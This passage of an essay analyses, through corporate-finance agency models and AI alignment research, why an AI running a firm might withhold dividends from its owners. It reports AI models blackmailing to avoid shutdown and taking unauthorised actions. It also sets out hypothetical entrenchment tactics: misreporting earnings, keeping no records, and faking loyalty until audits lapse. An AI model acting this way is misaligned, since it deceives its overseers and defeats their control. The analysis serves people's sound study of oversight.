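These figures assume that the owners never receive any money the AI keeps for the book. If the AI could pay out what was left after printing, and didn't mind the delay, it would do better to hold all 100 units until the book was out. The owners would then receive about 86 units on average. They would do worse if the AI had a limited goal that it could never finish. For example, an AI that wanted to keep one copy of the book safe forever would always have a reason to keep money to insure against another fire or flood.

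### Accepting what is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Suppose the AI accepts any plan that gives the book at least a 95% chance. It needs 44 units for that, counting in whole units, so it would accept any payout from zero to 56.

The manager's goal gives it no reason to prefer one of those payouts to another. If it picks a whole-number payout from among them at random, it will pay 28 units on average. If it takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of, it may well pay nothing, because leaving the money where it is requires no planning. If a developer told it to choose the acceptable plan that pays the owners most, it would pay 56, but that rule works by giving the owners a little weight, the same small λ as before.

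The payout also depends on the threshold. An AI that wanted a 99.9% chance would need all 100 units, and one that wanted 99.99% would need 133, so it would keep everything and look for more.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that satisficing agents tend to keep their options open, as optimal ones do. In one example, an agent's first choice gives it access to two outcomes and its second choice to only one. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks at random among those worth at least 3. In two of the six possible orders, both acceptable outcomes lie behind the first choice, so the agent certainly makes it. In the other four, it is equally likely to make either choice. Over all six orders, it makes the first choice two-thirds of the time, as often as an agent that always picks the best outcome.

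A target for payouts would produce a dividend, but a less ambitious target for the firm's books wouldn't by itself. An AI that was satisfied only if the owners received at least 50 units this year would pay them 50, and might then do anything with the rest.

### Aversion to risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to find each extra dollar less useful than the one before. The suggested measure of how well off an AI is with w dollars is

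u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where α sets how quickly the value of money falls. However rich the AI becomes, u never exceeds 1. With α at 0.01, the AI would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would also rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of controlling the universe. The purpose of the proposal is to make rebellion unattractive, since people could cheaply pay such an AI to cooperate.

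The formula has the same shape as the chance of printing the book, so it has the same effect on payouts. Forethought accepts that these AIs would still prefer more resources to fewer. Suppose the manager regards the firm's account as its own resources. If λ is zero, it keeps all $100,000. If it values each dollar its owners receive at one ten-millionth of the most value it could get from any amount of money, it keeps about $1,150 and pays out the other $98,850. Forethought also considers an AI with α 10,000 times lower, which could still be cheap enough to buy off. With the same concern for its owners, that AI would keep all $100,000.

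Fear of losses makes the reserve larger. With α at 0.01, a 10% chance of an unexpected $500 bill would lead the manager to hold about $276 more, although the bill would cost only $50 on average.

Risk aversion would help owners most by making the manager cheap to reward. Suppose the manager thinks that if it withholds the $100,000, it has a 50% chance of using the money for its own project and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. A risk-neutral AI would want more than $50,000 to give up that chance, but the AI with α at 0.01 would accept $70. Owners could offer it a small commission on payouts, much as hedge funds design traders' pay so that people who are cautious with their own money will take sensible risks with the fund's.

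In a discussion of the proposal, Thornley argues that risk-averse AIs would have a strong incentive to "bank" their gains. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could do this by making some. The printing firm's AI could likewise print books now, in case it loses the money later. That would end the hoarding but give the owners nothing. If the AI also valued payouts, however, it could bank its gains by paying a dividend, since the firm can't lose money it has already paid out.

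### Choosing among ordinary actions

A quantilizer, a design by the researcher Jessica Taylor, limits how hard an AI pursues its goal. It takes a collection of ordinary actions, such as what human managers have done in the same position, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth.

Suppose 15 of 100 human managers with this surplus would pay nothing. If the AI wants to print books, the top tenth of their decisions are all to pay nothing, so the AI pays nothing too.

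Quantilization protects owners better against unusual conduct than against common conduct. An AI that picks from the top tenth can't be more than ten times as likely as the human managers to do any particular thing. If one manager in 1,000 would hide the cash from the owners, the AI would do so at most one time in 100. Withholding a dividend for a year is too common for this limit to help much.

Firms withhold payouts for a whole decade less often than for a single year. If only 2% of comparable firms paid nothing for ten years, an AI that chose among ten-year records would pay nothing for ten years at most 20% of the time, whereas an AI that chose each year among single-year decisions would never pay. Owners would therefore want the AI to imitate long records, but nobody yet knows how to build a quantilizer reliably. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, someone who co-wrote the risk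 aversion proposal calls training one an open problem.

### Doing what the owners say

All these objectives make the payout depend on how the AI compares q with λ. A manager that defers to its owners doesn't need to make that comparison, so nobody has to estimate q or get λ right. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it, redirect it or shut it down. When the owners tell a fully corrigible manager to pay out 100 units, it does, even if it could have done something wonderful with the money.

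The AI may instead value obedience as one thing among several. Suppose following an instruction is worth 50 to the AI, each retained unit is worth 1, and λ is zero. The AI will obey an order to pay out 40 units and refuse an order to pay out 100. Owners of such an AI should ask for small payouts often, because the larger the surplus that builds up, the more the AI gains by refusing to pay it out. Bounded goals also help here. If no amount of money could be worth more than 1 to the AI, and obeying were worth 2, it would obey an order to pay out any amount.

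Forethought describes the current aim of AI companies as, loosely, constrained instruction-following, and thinks risk aversion fits that aim better than it fits a goal such as maximising welfare. A very cautious AI with a large goal of its own might refuse an instruction that slightly raised the chance of what it considered a catastrophe. An AI that considered disobeying its owners the worst outcome would not have that reason to refuse.

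If the owners say nothing, a purely obedient AI has no reason to move the 100 units, so they will probably stay in the account. An AI that also had other goals would follow those. A fiduciary would pay, or at least ask the owners. The difference is important because thousands of scattered shareholders may say nothing for years. They could give the AI a standing instruction to pay out everything above an agreed reserve unless they told it otherwise.

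Even then, the owners may depend on the AI to set the reserve. Suppose they tell it to keep just enough cash to hold the risk of missing a payroll below 1%. The AI forecasts the firm's income, so it decides how much cash that requires. An AI that wanted the money for its own project could influence the instructions it was given, then obey all of them and still keep most of the surplus.

An AI that defers to the owners must therefore also meet a demanding standard of honesty, because it could mislead them by choosing the gloomier of two defensible forecasts. The owners can ask someone who has no use for the cash to make a separate forecast. They can also compare the AI's past winter forecasts with what actually happened. If its errors are always in the same direction, the AI is either biased or unlucky.

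Obedience removes an AI's own motive for hoarding cash, but whether it pays shareholders still depends on whom it obeys. In a Delaware company the board decides on dividends, so an AI that followed the board would help Jensen's empire-building executives keep the money from shareholders.

### Training a manager to pay

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out four steps, the first of which is to make an AI follow instructions on safe inputs, meaning situations in which it has no real chance of going rogue successfully. Decisions about a small firm's dividend are mostly safe inputs, because the owners would soon notice a missing payment and could replace the AI. It is harder to make the same behavior carry over to an AI that the owners can no longer easily check or remove.

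Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tested how well such training carries over, though not with payouts. Some older models had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%.

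Examples that looked much less like the test worked better. In these, a user had the dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of direct practice, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of document training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

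A developer could adapt the advice method to payouts by training an AI to advise trustees, treasurers and family businesses on when to hold other people's money and when to hand it over. The developer could then put the AI in charge of a firm and see whether it paid the owners anything. I expect smaller gains than Kutasov and colleagues found, because holding 60 units instead of 40 usually isn't plainly wrong, as blackmail is.

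Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to train away ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks to train against. A benchmark for excessive reserves would require agreement on how much cash each firm should hold.

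Researchers have also trained risk aversion directly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and trained four Qwen and Gemma models to behave as though they had read one. Statements about the model's character worked better than rules for particular situations. The Gemma models became far more cautious in simple choices between gambles with stated odds, although the training included no such choices.

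The Qwen models changed much less on those menus, but when the researchers altered the form of the test, the best-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the menus themselves. Among the Gemma models, those trained on the menus did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question in one test, and a manager with that fault would hold too large a reserve.

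In the Gemma models, the new caution carried over strongly to computing time but only weakly to a user's money. The models may have failed to generalise, or they may distinguish their own money from other people's, as a fiduciary must. All four models also became keener on immediate rewards, but this would make an AI pay its owners sooner only if it already valued paying them.

The doubtful reading begins with Anthropic's own models. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, after direct practice on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which matters here because a firm may well give its AI manager its own name.

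Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update opens with a related worry that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. An owner who wanted to know why the manager had raised the reserve to 60 units might find nothing useful in its written reasoning.

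Models can also learn the right behavior for different reasons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if they had first been given different documents about their intended values. One AI manager might therefore learn from a thousand examples of paying dividends that the money belongs to the owners, while another learns from the same examples that it should pay when told. Both would pay when asked, but only the first would pay if the owners forgot to ask.

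Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes failures outside fictional laboratory dilemmas. During security tests, Claude models running without their usual safeguards took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is the more worrying fault in a manager that sets its own reserve, because there is always a respectable argument for holding a little more.

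In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Payouts are an easier case than most of what worries Hubinger. A developer can let an AI practise with real dividends, starting with small ones, and check the bank records, whereas nobody can safely let an AI practise with a real opportunity to take over the world. Checking the records works well if the AI has to pay when told, but badly if it has to decide how much to pay, because the developer would then also need to know the right amount.

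## Paying owners in order to stay in control

An AI manager that cares nothing for its owners may still pay them to avoid being replaced. In the payout condition, π represents this side benefit of paying. The book-printing AI's choice depended on an assumed figure for how much a payout would lower its chance of dismissal. In economists' models, that reduction depends mostly on how much the owners would get if they dismissed the manager.

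### Paying just enough

*Outside Equity* (Myers 2000) models a firm whose insiders can take its cash because no court can verify how much comes in. The outside investors have enforceable rights to the firm's assets. To stop them from using those rights, the insiders pay a dividend each period that is just large enough to persuade them to stay invested for one more. Either an agreement or the cost of acting together must also limit the investors' ability to use their rights.

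*A Lintner Model of Payout and Managerial Rents* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2012) built on this. In its model, managers are entirely self-interested and take what economists call rents, such as above-market salaries, secure jobs and generous pensions. The shareholders' only right is to take over the firm and remove the managers. Doing so is expensive, because shareholders have to organise and the firm may lose knowledge that only its managers had.

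Let W₀ be the firm's value this year after subtracting its debts, and let φ be the share of that value the owners would end up with if they intervened. If they don't intervene, they have this year's payout, D₀, plus their stake next year, E₁, discounted at the rate r they could earn elsewhere. The managers keep their jobs if

D₀ + E₁/(1 + r) ≥ φW₀.

This is the governance constraint. Managers of this kind pay no more than they have to, so the two sides end up equal.

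An AI running a firm can spend the firm's money on its own goal in ways the owners could never recover, such as printing books and giving them away. This spending takes the place of the rents a human manager might extract, such as a pension, which an AI has no use for.

Suppose the printing firm makes $80,000 a year, has no debt and never grows. Discounted at 8%, its future profits are worth $1,000,000, and it has another $80,000 of profit in the bank. The owners can intervene now and recover a share of $1,080,000, or they can take a payout and keep the option of intervening later in a firm worth $1,000,000.

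| | Owners could recover 80% | Owners could recover 30% |
|---|---|---|
| By intervening now | $864,000 | $324,000 |
| By intervening after this year's payout | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| Smallest payout that stops them | $64,000 | $24,000 |
| Left for free books | $16,000 | $56,000 |

If the owners could recover 80% and the AI paid them only $60,000, they would have $860,000 in all. They could get $4,000 more by intervening, so they would remove the AI.

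The side benefit of paying therefore comes from bringing the total up to $64,000, which saves all of the AI's future output of books. Paying more saves nothing further, so when λ is zero, the AI pays exactly $64,000.

The AI may not know how strong the owners are. Suppose it thinks φ is either 0.8 (strong owners) or 0.3 (weak owners). Paying $64,000 is safe and leaves enough to print 3,200 books a year at $5 each. Paying $24,000 leaves enough for 11,200, but strong owners would dismiss the AI and it would print none. The AI would print more books on average by trying the lower payout if it puts the chance that the owners are weak above two in seven (about 29%). If it survives, it also learns that it can go on paying $24,000. A risk-averse AI would be slower to try this, and any AI would do worse on average by trying it with owners who had already removed one manager for underpaying.

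### Why payouts rise with the manager's own spending

Call the money that the AI spends on its own goal this year R₀. The firm's value is the money that leaves it this year plus the discounted value of what remains:

W₀ = D₀ + R₀ + W₁/(1 + r).

Next year the AI will again pay just enough, so E₁ will be φW₁. Put both of these into the governance constraint, with its two sides equal, and the terms in W₁ cancel. That leaves D₀ = φ(D₀ + R₀), or

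D₀ = R₀ × φ/(1 − φ).

Lambrecht and Myers proved that this holds regardless of the managers' attitude to risk or how profits fluctuate. For every $1 the manager spends on itself, it must pay the owners $4 when φ is 0.8 and about 43 cents when φ is 0.3.

The AI can't avoid paying the owners by borrowing. Suppose it wants another $10,000 for books, and the owners could recover 80% of the firm's value net of debt. Each dollar it borrows reduces what they could recover by 80 cents, and they want those 80 cents now. So it has to borrow $50,000, pay out $40,000 and spend the other $10,000 on books. The managers in Lambrecht and Myers's model borrow this way to keep up their rents in a bad year, which also gives shareholders a steady dividend.

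The value that a bad investment destroys counts as the manager's own spending. The second press would destroy $50,000, which the owners couldn't recover. At 80%, the AI would have to pay the owners $200,000 to accept this, and would probably drop the idea. At 30%, it would have to pay them only about $21,400.

### A manager that only saves

If R₀ is zero in that formula, D₀ is zero too. The threat of dismissal makes a manager pay the owners when the manager takes money for its own purposes, but an AI saving for a distant project isn't taking any yet.

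Suppose the AI invests the whole $80,000 at 8%, in assets that the owners could recover as easily as the rest of the firm. The firm is still worth $1,080,000. Owners who can recover 80% of it would get $864,000 by intervening today, or the same amount in present value by intervening next year. They gain nothing by acting now, and next year they will face the same choice. The threat to intervene fails because no single delay costs the owners anything, which is also why a loyal manager can put off a payout year after year.

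Human managers rarely go that far, because they want to enjoy their rents while they are alive. But Lambrecht and Myers (2014), in *The Dynamics of Investment, Payout and Debt*, found that cautious managers hold back both rents and payouts, so the firm pays off its debts and may then build up a "cash mountain" like Apple's or Microsoft's. An AI with no wants of its own could hold back payouts for much longer.

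The owners do have one strong reason not to let the cash balance grow, because the AI might spend all of it before they could stop it. Say that the business is worth $1,000,000, the firm also holds C in cash, and the owners could recover 80% of the total. If the AI discounts future books at 8%, staying in its post is worth the other 20% to it, or 0.2 × ($1,000,000 + C). Spending the whole balance on books and losing its post is worth C, which is more than staying once C passes $250,000. An AI that saved $80,000 a year at 8% interest would reach that balance in the third year.

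If the owners could recover only 30%, the balance would have to pass about $2.3 million, because the AI would have much more to lose by being removed. Strong owners therefore need either earlier payouts than weak owners do or a bank that won't release large sums without their approval.

### Depending on outside money

Jensen's managers wanted to avoid the scrutiny that comes with raising outside money. Frank Easterbrook, an American legal scholar, argued in 1984 that this scrutiny is a reason for dividends. It isn't practical for scattered shareholders to watch managers closely, but a bank will do so before lending to the firm. *Why do companies pay dividends?*, a blog post that draws on Easterbrook, describes the function of dividends as keeping firms in the capital market.

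This would explain why so many firms raise money in the same year they pay it out. Farre-Mensa and colleagues found that most of those firms didn't generate enough cash to cover both their investments and their payouts. DeAngelo and Stulz make the related point that if 25 large companies had not paid dividends, their managers would have controlled all the accumulated cash with no additional monitoring.

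Inspection by outside investors is a better reason for owners to want dividends than for a manager to pay them, since most managers would rather avoid it. An AI would pay dividends for this reason only if it needed more money than the firm could earn. Suppose it wants $2 million for a new plant. Investors who have watched it pay out $64,000 a year for ten years have some reason to think they will get their money back, so a record of payouts may get the plant built years earlier.

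In Zwiebel's *Dynamic capital structure under managerial entrenchment* (1996), managers want to expand the firm, even through bad projects, but if they waste too much, someone will take it over and replace them. So they take on debt. If they then spend money on bad projects, the firm may default, and they would lose their posts. A raider who can see this has little to gain from a takeover. Jensen had favoured debt because it restrained managers. In Zwiebel's model, managers choose that restraint themselves, along with a matching dividend policy, to avoid being replaced.

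The printing firm's AI could do the same by borrowing $500,000 at 7% and paying all of it to the owners. Interest would take $35,000 of each year's $80,000 profit, so the AI couldn't buy an $80,000 press out of one year's profit without missing a payment. The loan must go to the owners, because if the $500,000 stayed in the bank, the AI could cover the interest and still buy the press.

The promise is credible only if the lender is willing to enforce it. *When Managers Can't Commit* (Wang, 2011) extends Zwiebel's model to managers who are partly irreplaceable. A creditor would rather renegotiate with such a manager than push the firm into default and lose the manager's skills. Because everyone can foresee this, only less able managers can use debt to deter a takeover. By the same logic, a bank might accept late payments year after year from an AI that nobody could replace.

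### What removes the threat

How much the owners could recover depends on practical matters, and an AI manager can influence several of them.

One is whether anybody else can run the firm. If the AI has written all the software, dealt with all the suppliers and left no usable records, owners who remove it may only be able to sell the building and the machines, which could easily fetch 30% of what the firm is worth as a going concern. If owners could recover only 30% instead of 80%, the AI would have another $40,000 a year for books, which is worth $500,000 at 8%. The AI could bring this about just by never writing anything down, so untidy records are a more serious warning than they look.

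Owners also have to know what the firm earns. If it earns $80,000 but the AI reports $50,000, owners who could recover 80% will accept $40,000. The AI then has $40,000 for books instead of $16,000. Such a false report would be fraud, but an AI could legally achieve some of the same effect by choosing cautious accounting methods and pessimistic forecasts.

Slow courts weaken the owners even when the law is on their side. *Shareholder Dividend Options* (1995) notes that American state courts leave dividends to the directors' discretion. Shareholders therefore usually have to threaten removal instead of suing for payment. Suppose the AI's backers contest its removal in court, and the owners get the firm back intact after five years in which the AI has spent all the profits. At an 8% discount rate, getting the firm back in five years is worth 68% as much to the owners as getting it back today,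 before legal fees.

The threat of dismissal also works only if the AI cares about keeping control in the future. In Lambrecht and Myers's model, managers have no fixed last day. An AI that cares only about the town's bicentenary loses nothing if it is dismissed the day after, so on the day itself it will spend everything it can on the book. Owners who know the date should intervene the year before. But then the AI has no reason to pay them in that year either, so they should intervene a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. Owners who don't know the date may get regular payouts until the year the AI empties the firm.

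Dismissal may not be a loss for some AIs. A human executive loses the salary even if the replacement has identical plans. But an AI that wants books printed, for example, loses nothing if its successor is a copy of the same model with the same aim. The owners would have to threaten to bring in a manager with different aims, and they might not be able to find one if every good system came from one developer.

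Owners who can't rely on removing a manager could instead give it the money for a limited time. Myers's *Outside Equity Financing* compares a corporation, where investors commit their assets indefinitely but can eject the insiders at any time, with a partnership, where they commit the assets for a specified period. A partnership suits owners who doubt they could ever agree to dismiss an AI, provided somebody will enforce the end date.

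### Evidence from countries and cash balances

If pressure from owners produces payouts, firms should pay more where the law gives shareholders more power. Rafael La Porta and colleagues (2000) tested this against the rival idea that dividends substitute for legal protection in *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World*, using data on about 4,000 companies in 33 countries. Under the rival idea, a firm might pay more where shareholders have weak legal protection, because it has to earn investors' trust before it can sell them shares, as the AI that wanted a new plant did.

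The results supported pressure over reputation as the explanation for dividends, since firms paid higher dividends in countries that protected small shareholders better. In those countries, fast-growing firms also paid less than slow-growing ones, which fits the idea that shareholders who feel safe will wait for their money when the firm has good uses for it.

Countries differ in many other ways, though. *A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends* (Fidrmuc and Jacob, 2008) studied 6,982 firms in 41 countries and found higher payouts where people were more individualistic, less deferential to authority and more comfortable with uncertainty. Culture explained the differences better than the origins of each country's legal system did. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a firm run by an AI, but perhaps whether owners habitually complain matters as much as whether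 they have the right to.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing firms within one country. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2004), in *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings*, studied 1,958 American companies between 1990 and 2003. They counted a firm as badly governed if it had many defences against takeovers or, in a separate test, if few large institutions held big blocks of its shares. Then they estimated how much a firm's market value rose with each extra dollar of cash. If investors expect a manager to waste a dollar, they should pay less than a dollar for it.

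In the version of their study published in 2007, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith estimated that investors valued a dollar in a badly governed firm at between $0.42 and $0.88, depending on the measure, and that good governance roughly doubled that value. These figures are often cited, but they are less reliable than they look. *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash* (Halford, McConnell and colleagues, 2014) points out that the same study valued a dollar in a well governed firm at $1.27 or $1.62. An extra dollar shouldn't be worth much more than it would cost to raise one, which is about $1.09 for the average listed American firm. For $1.62 to be right, an ordinary, well run company would have to lose 38% of the money it raises to the cost of raising it.

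Halford and colleagues also found that, for the average firm, the method values a dollar of cash at $1.07 when cash rises but $0.15 when it falls. They suspect that investors learn other things about the business from a change in its cash, and that the method includes the effect of this news in its estimate of the cash's value. So the exact prices are not very reliable. But Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith found a similar gap between well and badly governed firms with a second method, based on the ratio of market value to book value, which this criticism doesn't directly address.

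Badly governed firms, meaning those with many takeover defences, used up more than half of their excess cash within five years, while well governed firms held on to theirs. Among firms that spent excess cash, the badly governed ones then earned lower returns on their assets. Harford, Mansi and Maxwell's *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings* likewise concludes that investors expect badly governed firms to waste money, for instance by overpaying for other companies. However, it found little evidence that excess cash changed the link between governance and profitability.

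A large bank balance is a poor sign that human managers have escaped their owners' control, because managers who escape tend to spend the money on something big. An AI that wanted more presses would spend it too, and owners could look for evidence in falling returns. An AI saving for a distant goal might leave no evidence, because its returns would be fine and its large balance would look prudent.

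### Whether AI makes owners stronger or weaker

Much of the cost of intervening is human labour, and AI could do that work cheaply. An owner's AI could read every invoice the firm has received and compare the manager's winter forecasts with what happened. Thousands of small shareholders who would never open a company report could each have an AI assistant read it and vote for them. An AI manager could also be easier to replace, because it has no notice period and a possible successor could practise on a copy of the firm's books for months beforehand.

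According to *Corporate capital structure, investment & payout*, Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of research by Lambrecht and Myers, hostile acquirers have little or no cost of collective action, so they can force changes that scattered shareholders can't. If cheap auditing and easy replacement of the printing firm's AI raised ordinary owners' recoverable share to 95%, the AI would have to pay them $76,000 a year and would have $4,000 left for books.

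The opposing argument is that owners already have little control over their firms and that AI will leave them with less. An index fund investor has a tiny stake in each of several hundred companies and no reason to study any of them, while each company's managers think about that company all day. AI managers would know more than human ones, act faster and perhaps coordinate with one another. Human owners would find the newest and fastest-growing businesses hardest to understand, and most of the money would be in those businesses.

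People who take this view sometimes compare today's shareholders with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Landowners held most of the capital and much of the political power, but they lost their dominant position within a century or two as new kinds of capital grew. A little of the new wealth went to other people every year and compounded, which was enough to displace the landowners without anyone taking their property.

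The comparison is better evidence about power than about income. If AI systems took control of 1% of the owners' remaining share of all wealth each year, the owners would have half their original share after 69 years. But if total wealth grew 5% a year over that time, the owners' wealth would still be about 14 times what it was at the start. A household living on dividends could do very well, as long as the dividends kept coming.

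But an AI that had saved its own money outside the firm would lose less if the owners removed it, because it could still print its books. Each year of successful saving would reduce the share π, and payouts that had depended on the threat of dismissal would shrink too.

AI will probably strengthen the position of owners of ordinary businesses and weaken that of owners of unusual ones. A printing firm keeps standard accounts, and several AI systems could run it. If a company's AI has designed its factories and written its software, an auditor has nothing to compare the company with, and a successor system might take years to learn how it works. Owners can make their firm more like the printing firm by keeping their own copies of the records, paying for an AI auditor from a different developer and occasionally letting another system run the business for a week.

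### Why regular payouts don't prove loyalty

Suppose two printing firms have each paid their owners $64,000 of the $80,000 available each year for ten years. The first firm's AI is loyal and puts the remaining $16,000 into repairs and a reserve. The second firm's AI spends it on free books and records the cost as advertising. If the owners initially thought the two kinds of manager were equally likely, ten years of payouts should not change their view, because both kinds would have paid the same amount.

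A steady dividend is no better as evidence. In the 1950s the economist John Lintner interviewed managers at 28 large manufacturers and found that companies move their dividends only part of the way towards a target each year. If the printing firm's lasting yearly profit rises from $80,000 to $100,000, its target payout rises from $64,000 to $80,000. If the firm closes 30% of the gap each year, it pays $68,800 in the first year and $72,160 in the second. Investors tend to find this restraint reassuring, but Lambrecht and Myers derived the same pattern from managers who have no loyalty to shareholders and dislike sudden changes in their own rents.

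The two AIs would behave differently if the owners lost some of their power. With only 30% recoverable, the loyal one would go on paying and the other would cut the payout to $24,000. Owners can't safely weaken themselves to test this, but they can look at past periods when they were weakened for other reasons, such as the year a large shareholder sold out or a lawsuit tied up the board. If the payout fell then but profits didn't, that would suggest the AI pays in order to stay in control.

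Paying more than the threat requires is somewhat better evidence, though an AI might do that to gain the owners' trust. Suppose it pays the full $80,000 for ten years and prints no free books. The owners relax, cancel the outside audit and stop keeping up the records, so that they could then recover only 30%. At a discount rate of 8%, giving up $16,000 a year for ten years costs the AI about $107,000 in today's money, while having $56,000 a year for books from then on, instead of $16,000, is worth about $232,000.

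## Rules that force money out of a firm

Owners who can't tell whether an AI manager is loyal can try to depend less on its loyalty by binding the firm to pay on terms the AI can't change. Lenders, legislators and judges have tried this with human managers. Their rules work best when the sum owed is hard to manipulate and the manager loses more by withholding it than by paying it, but few rules meet both conditions.

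### Debt

Jensen trusted debt more than a promised dividend because a loan contract fixes the interest and the payment date, and lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment.

A firm's owners can also be its lenders. Suppose the printing firm gives its owners $500,000 of its own 7% notes in exchange for some of their shares. It then owes them $35,000 a year, however bad a winter the AI forecasts and whatever profit it reports. Investors in the buyouts that Jensen admired often held both debt and shares in roughly fixed proportions, an arrangement called strip financing. Each missed payment gave them new powers, such as seats on the board, which made the managers easier to replace. Because the same people held both, they also had little reason to fight one another over a failing firm.

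Investors seem to value such promises. In studies that Jensen cites, share prices rose by 21.9% over two days when companies swapped debt for common shares, and fell by 9.9% when companies did the reverse. Tax savings explain only some of this, since prices also rose after exchanges that had no tax effect. Investors may also take such a swap as a sign that managers expect steady profits, so the figures don't measure how much waste the debt prevented.

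A fixed payment won't capture the surplus from a good year, so lenders sometimes add a cash sweep, which sends them an agreed share of the cash left after interest and approved spending. If the printing firm has $45,000 left and the sweep takes half, $22,500 goes to repaying the notes. An AI can shrink the sweep by spending the money before the lender measures the balance. The sweep also gradually removes the debt that forces the firm to pay out cash. Repaying $22,500 cuts the next year's interest by $1,575, and a firm with no debt left can hoard freely.

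The AI could also borrow from a bank each year to pay the interest, so the notes would have to forbid new loans. Even then, the interest would be due in bad years too. In a year when the firm generated only $20,000, paying it would use up half the $30,000 winter cushion. Jensen accepted that debt does less good in a fast-growing firm with excellent projects.

### Taxes on keeping money

An American real estate investment trust, a company that mostly owns rental property or mortgages, pays no corporate income tax on the profits it distributes. In return, under the U.S. Code as of February 2026, it must pay dividends of at least 90% of its taxable income, excluding net capital gains and with an allowance for some income it hasn't received in cash. The trust calculates this income itself for its tax return. If it pays too little, it normally loses its special status and owes tax like any other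 company.

Suppose an AI runs a trust that has $600,000 of rent left each year after running costs. The trust can deduct $250,000 for depreciation, the wear on its buildings, which takes no cash out of the firm. Its taxable income is therefore $350,000 and its minimum dividend is $315,000.

| | Pays the minimum | Pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from rents | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Dividend | $315,000 | $0 |
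| Corporate tax at 21% | $7,350 | $73,500 |
| Cash kept | $277,650 | $526,500 |

An AI that paid $300,000 would keep an extra $15,000 and owe an extra $66,150 in tax, so it has no reason to pay slightly less than required. But if it paid nothing, it would have almost twice as much cash as if it had complied. Each dollar of dividend saves 21 cents in tax, which adds only 0.21 to π. If the AI values a dollar in the firm at 1, it will still keep the money unless λ is at least 0.79. Human managers have other reasons to comply, including the anger of shareholders who bought the shares for income.

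The U.S. *Internal Revenue Code* penalizes ordinary companies for hoarding profits rather than rewarding them for paying out. Its accumulated earnings tax, set at 20% since 2013, applies to companies that let profits build up so that shareholders can avoid income tax on dividends. The company decides how much money it needs, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, may later challenge the figure.

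The IRS usually starts from the cost of running the business through one cycle of making goods, selling them and collecting the money, according to The Tax Adviser's *A resurgence of the accumulated earnings tax?* (2022). If the printing firm's cycle lasts 73 days, or a fifth of a year, its costs of $800,000 a year would justify $160,000 in cash, more than five times its winter cushion. The law, as reproduced by Tax Notes, also gives most companies a minimum credit that lets them accumulate $250,000 in total without justifying it.

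Above those amounts, the firm needs specific, definite and feasible plans for the money. The Tax Adviser recommends writing these plans down when they are made, which an AI could do very thoroughly. Buying equipment is an accepted reason to retain earnings, so the tax is more likely to hit a firm that holds idle cash than one that invests it badly. The AI could probably avoid the tax by spending the $80,000 on the press that earns 3%.

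A company that has kept more than it reasonably needs must prove that it wasn't trying to avoid shareholders' tax. The printing firm's AI could honestly reply that it wanted the money for books and had never thought about the owners' tax. If the IRS rejected this defence, the AI would lose $16,000 of the $80,000 and keep $64,000. The owners would also be worse off, since their firm pays the tax.

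### The 5% rule for foundations

The penalty for American private foundations is much harsher. A private foundation is a charity usually funded by a gift from one family or company, and it must spend about 5% of the average value of its investments on charitable purposes each year. Congress set the minimum at 6% in 1969 and lowered it to 5% in 1976.

The foundation calculates the sum itself and has until the end of the following year to pay it. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall for each year or part of a year that the shortfall remains. It owes another 100% if it doesn't make up the shortfall within 90 days of being notified. The IRS's *Taxes on private foundation failure to distribute income* adds that paying these taxes doesn't cancel the original obligation.

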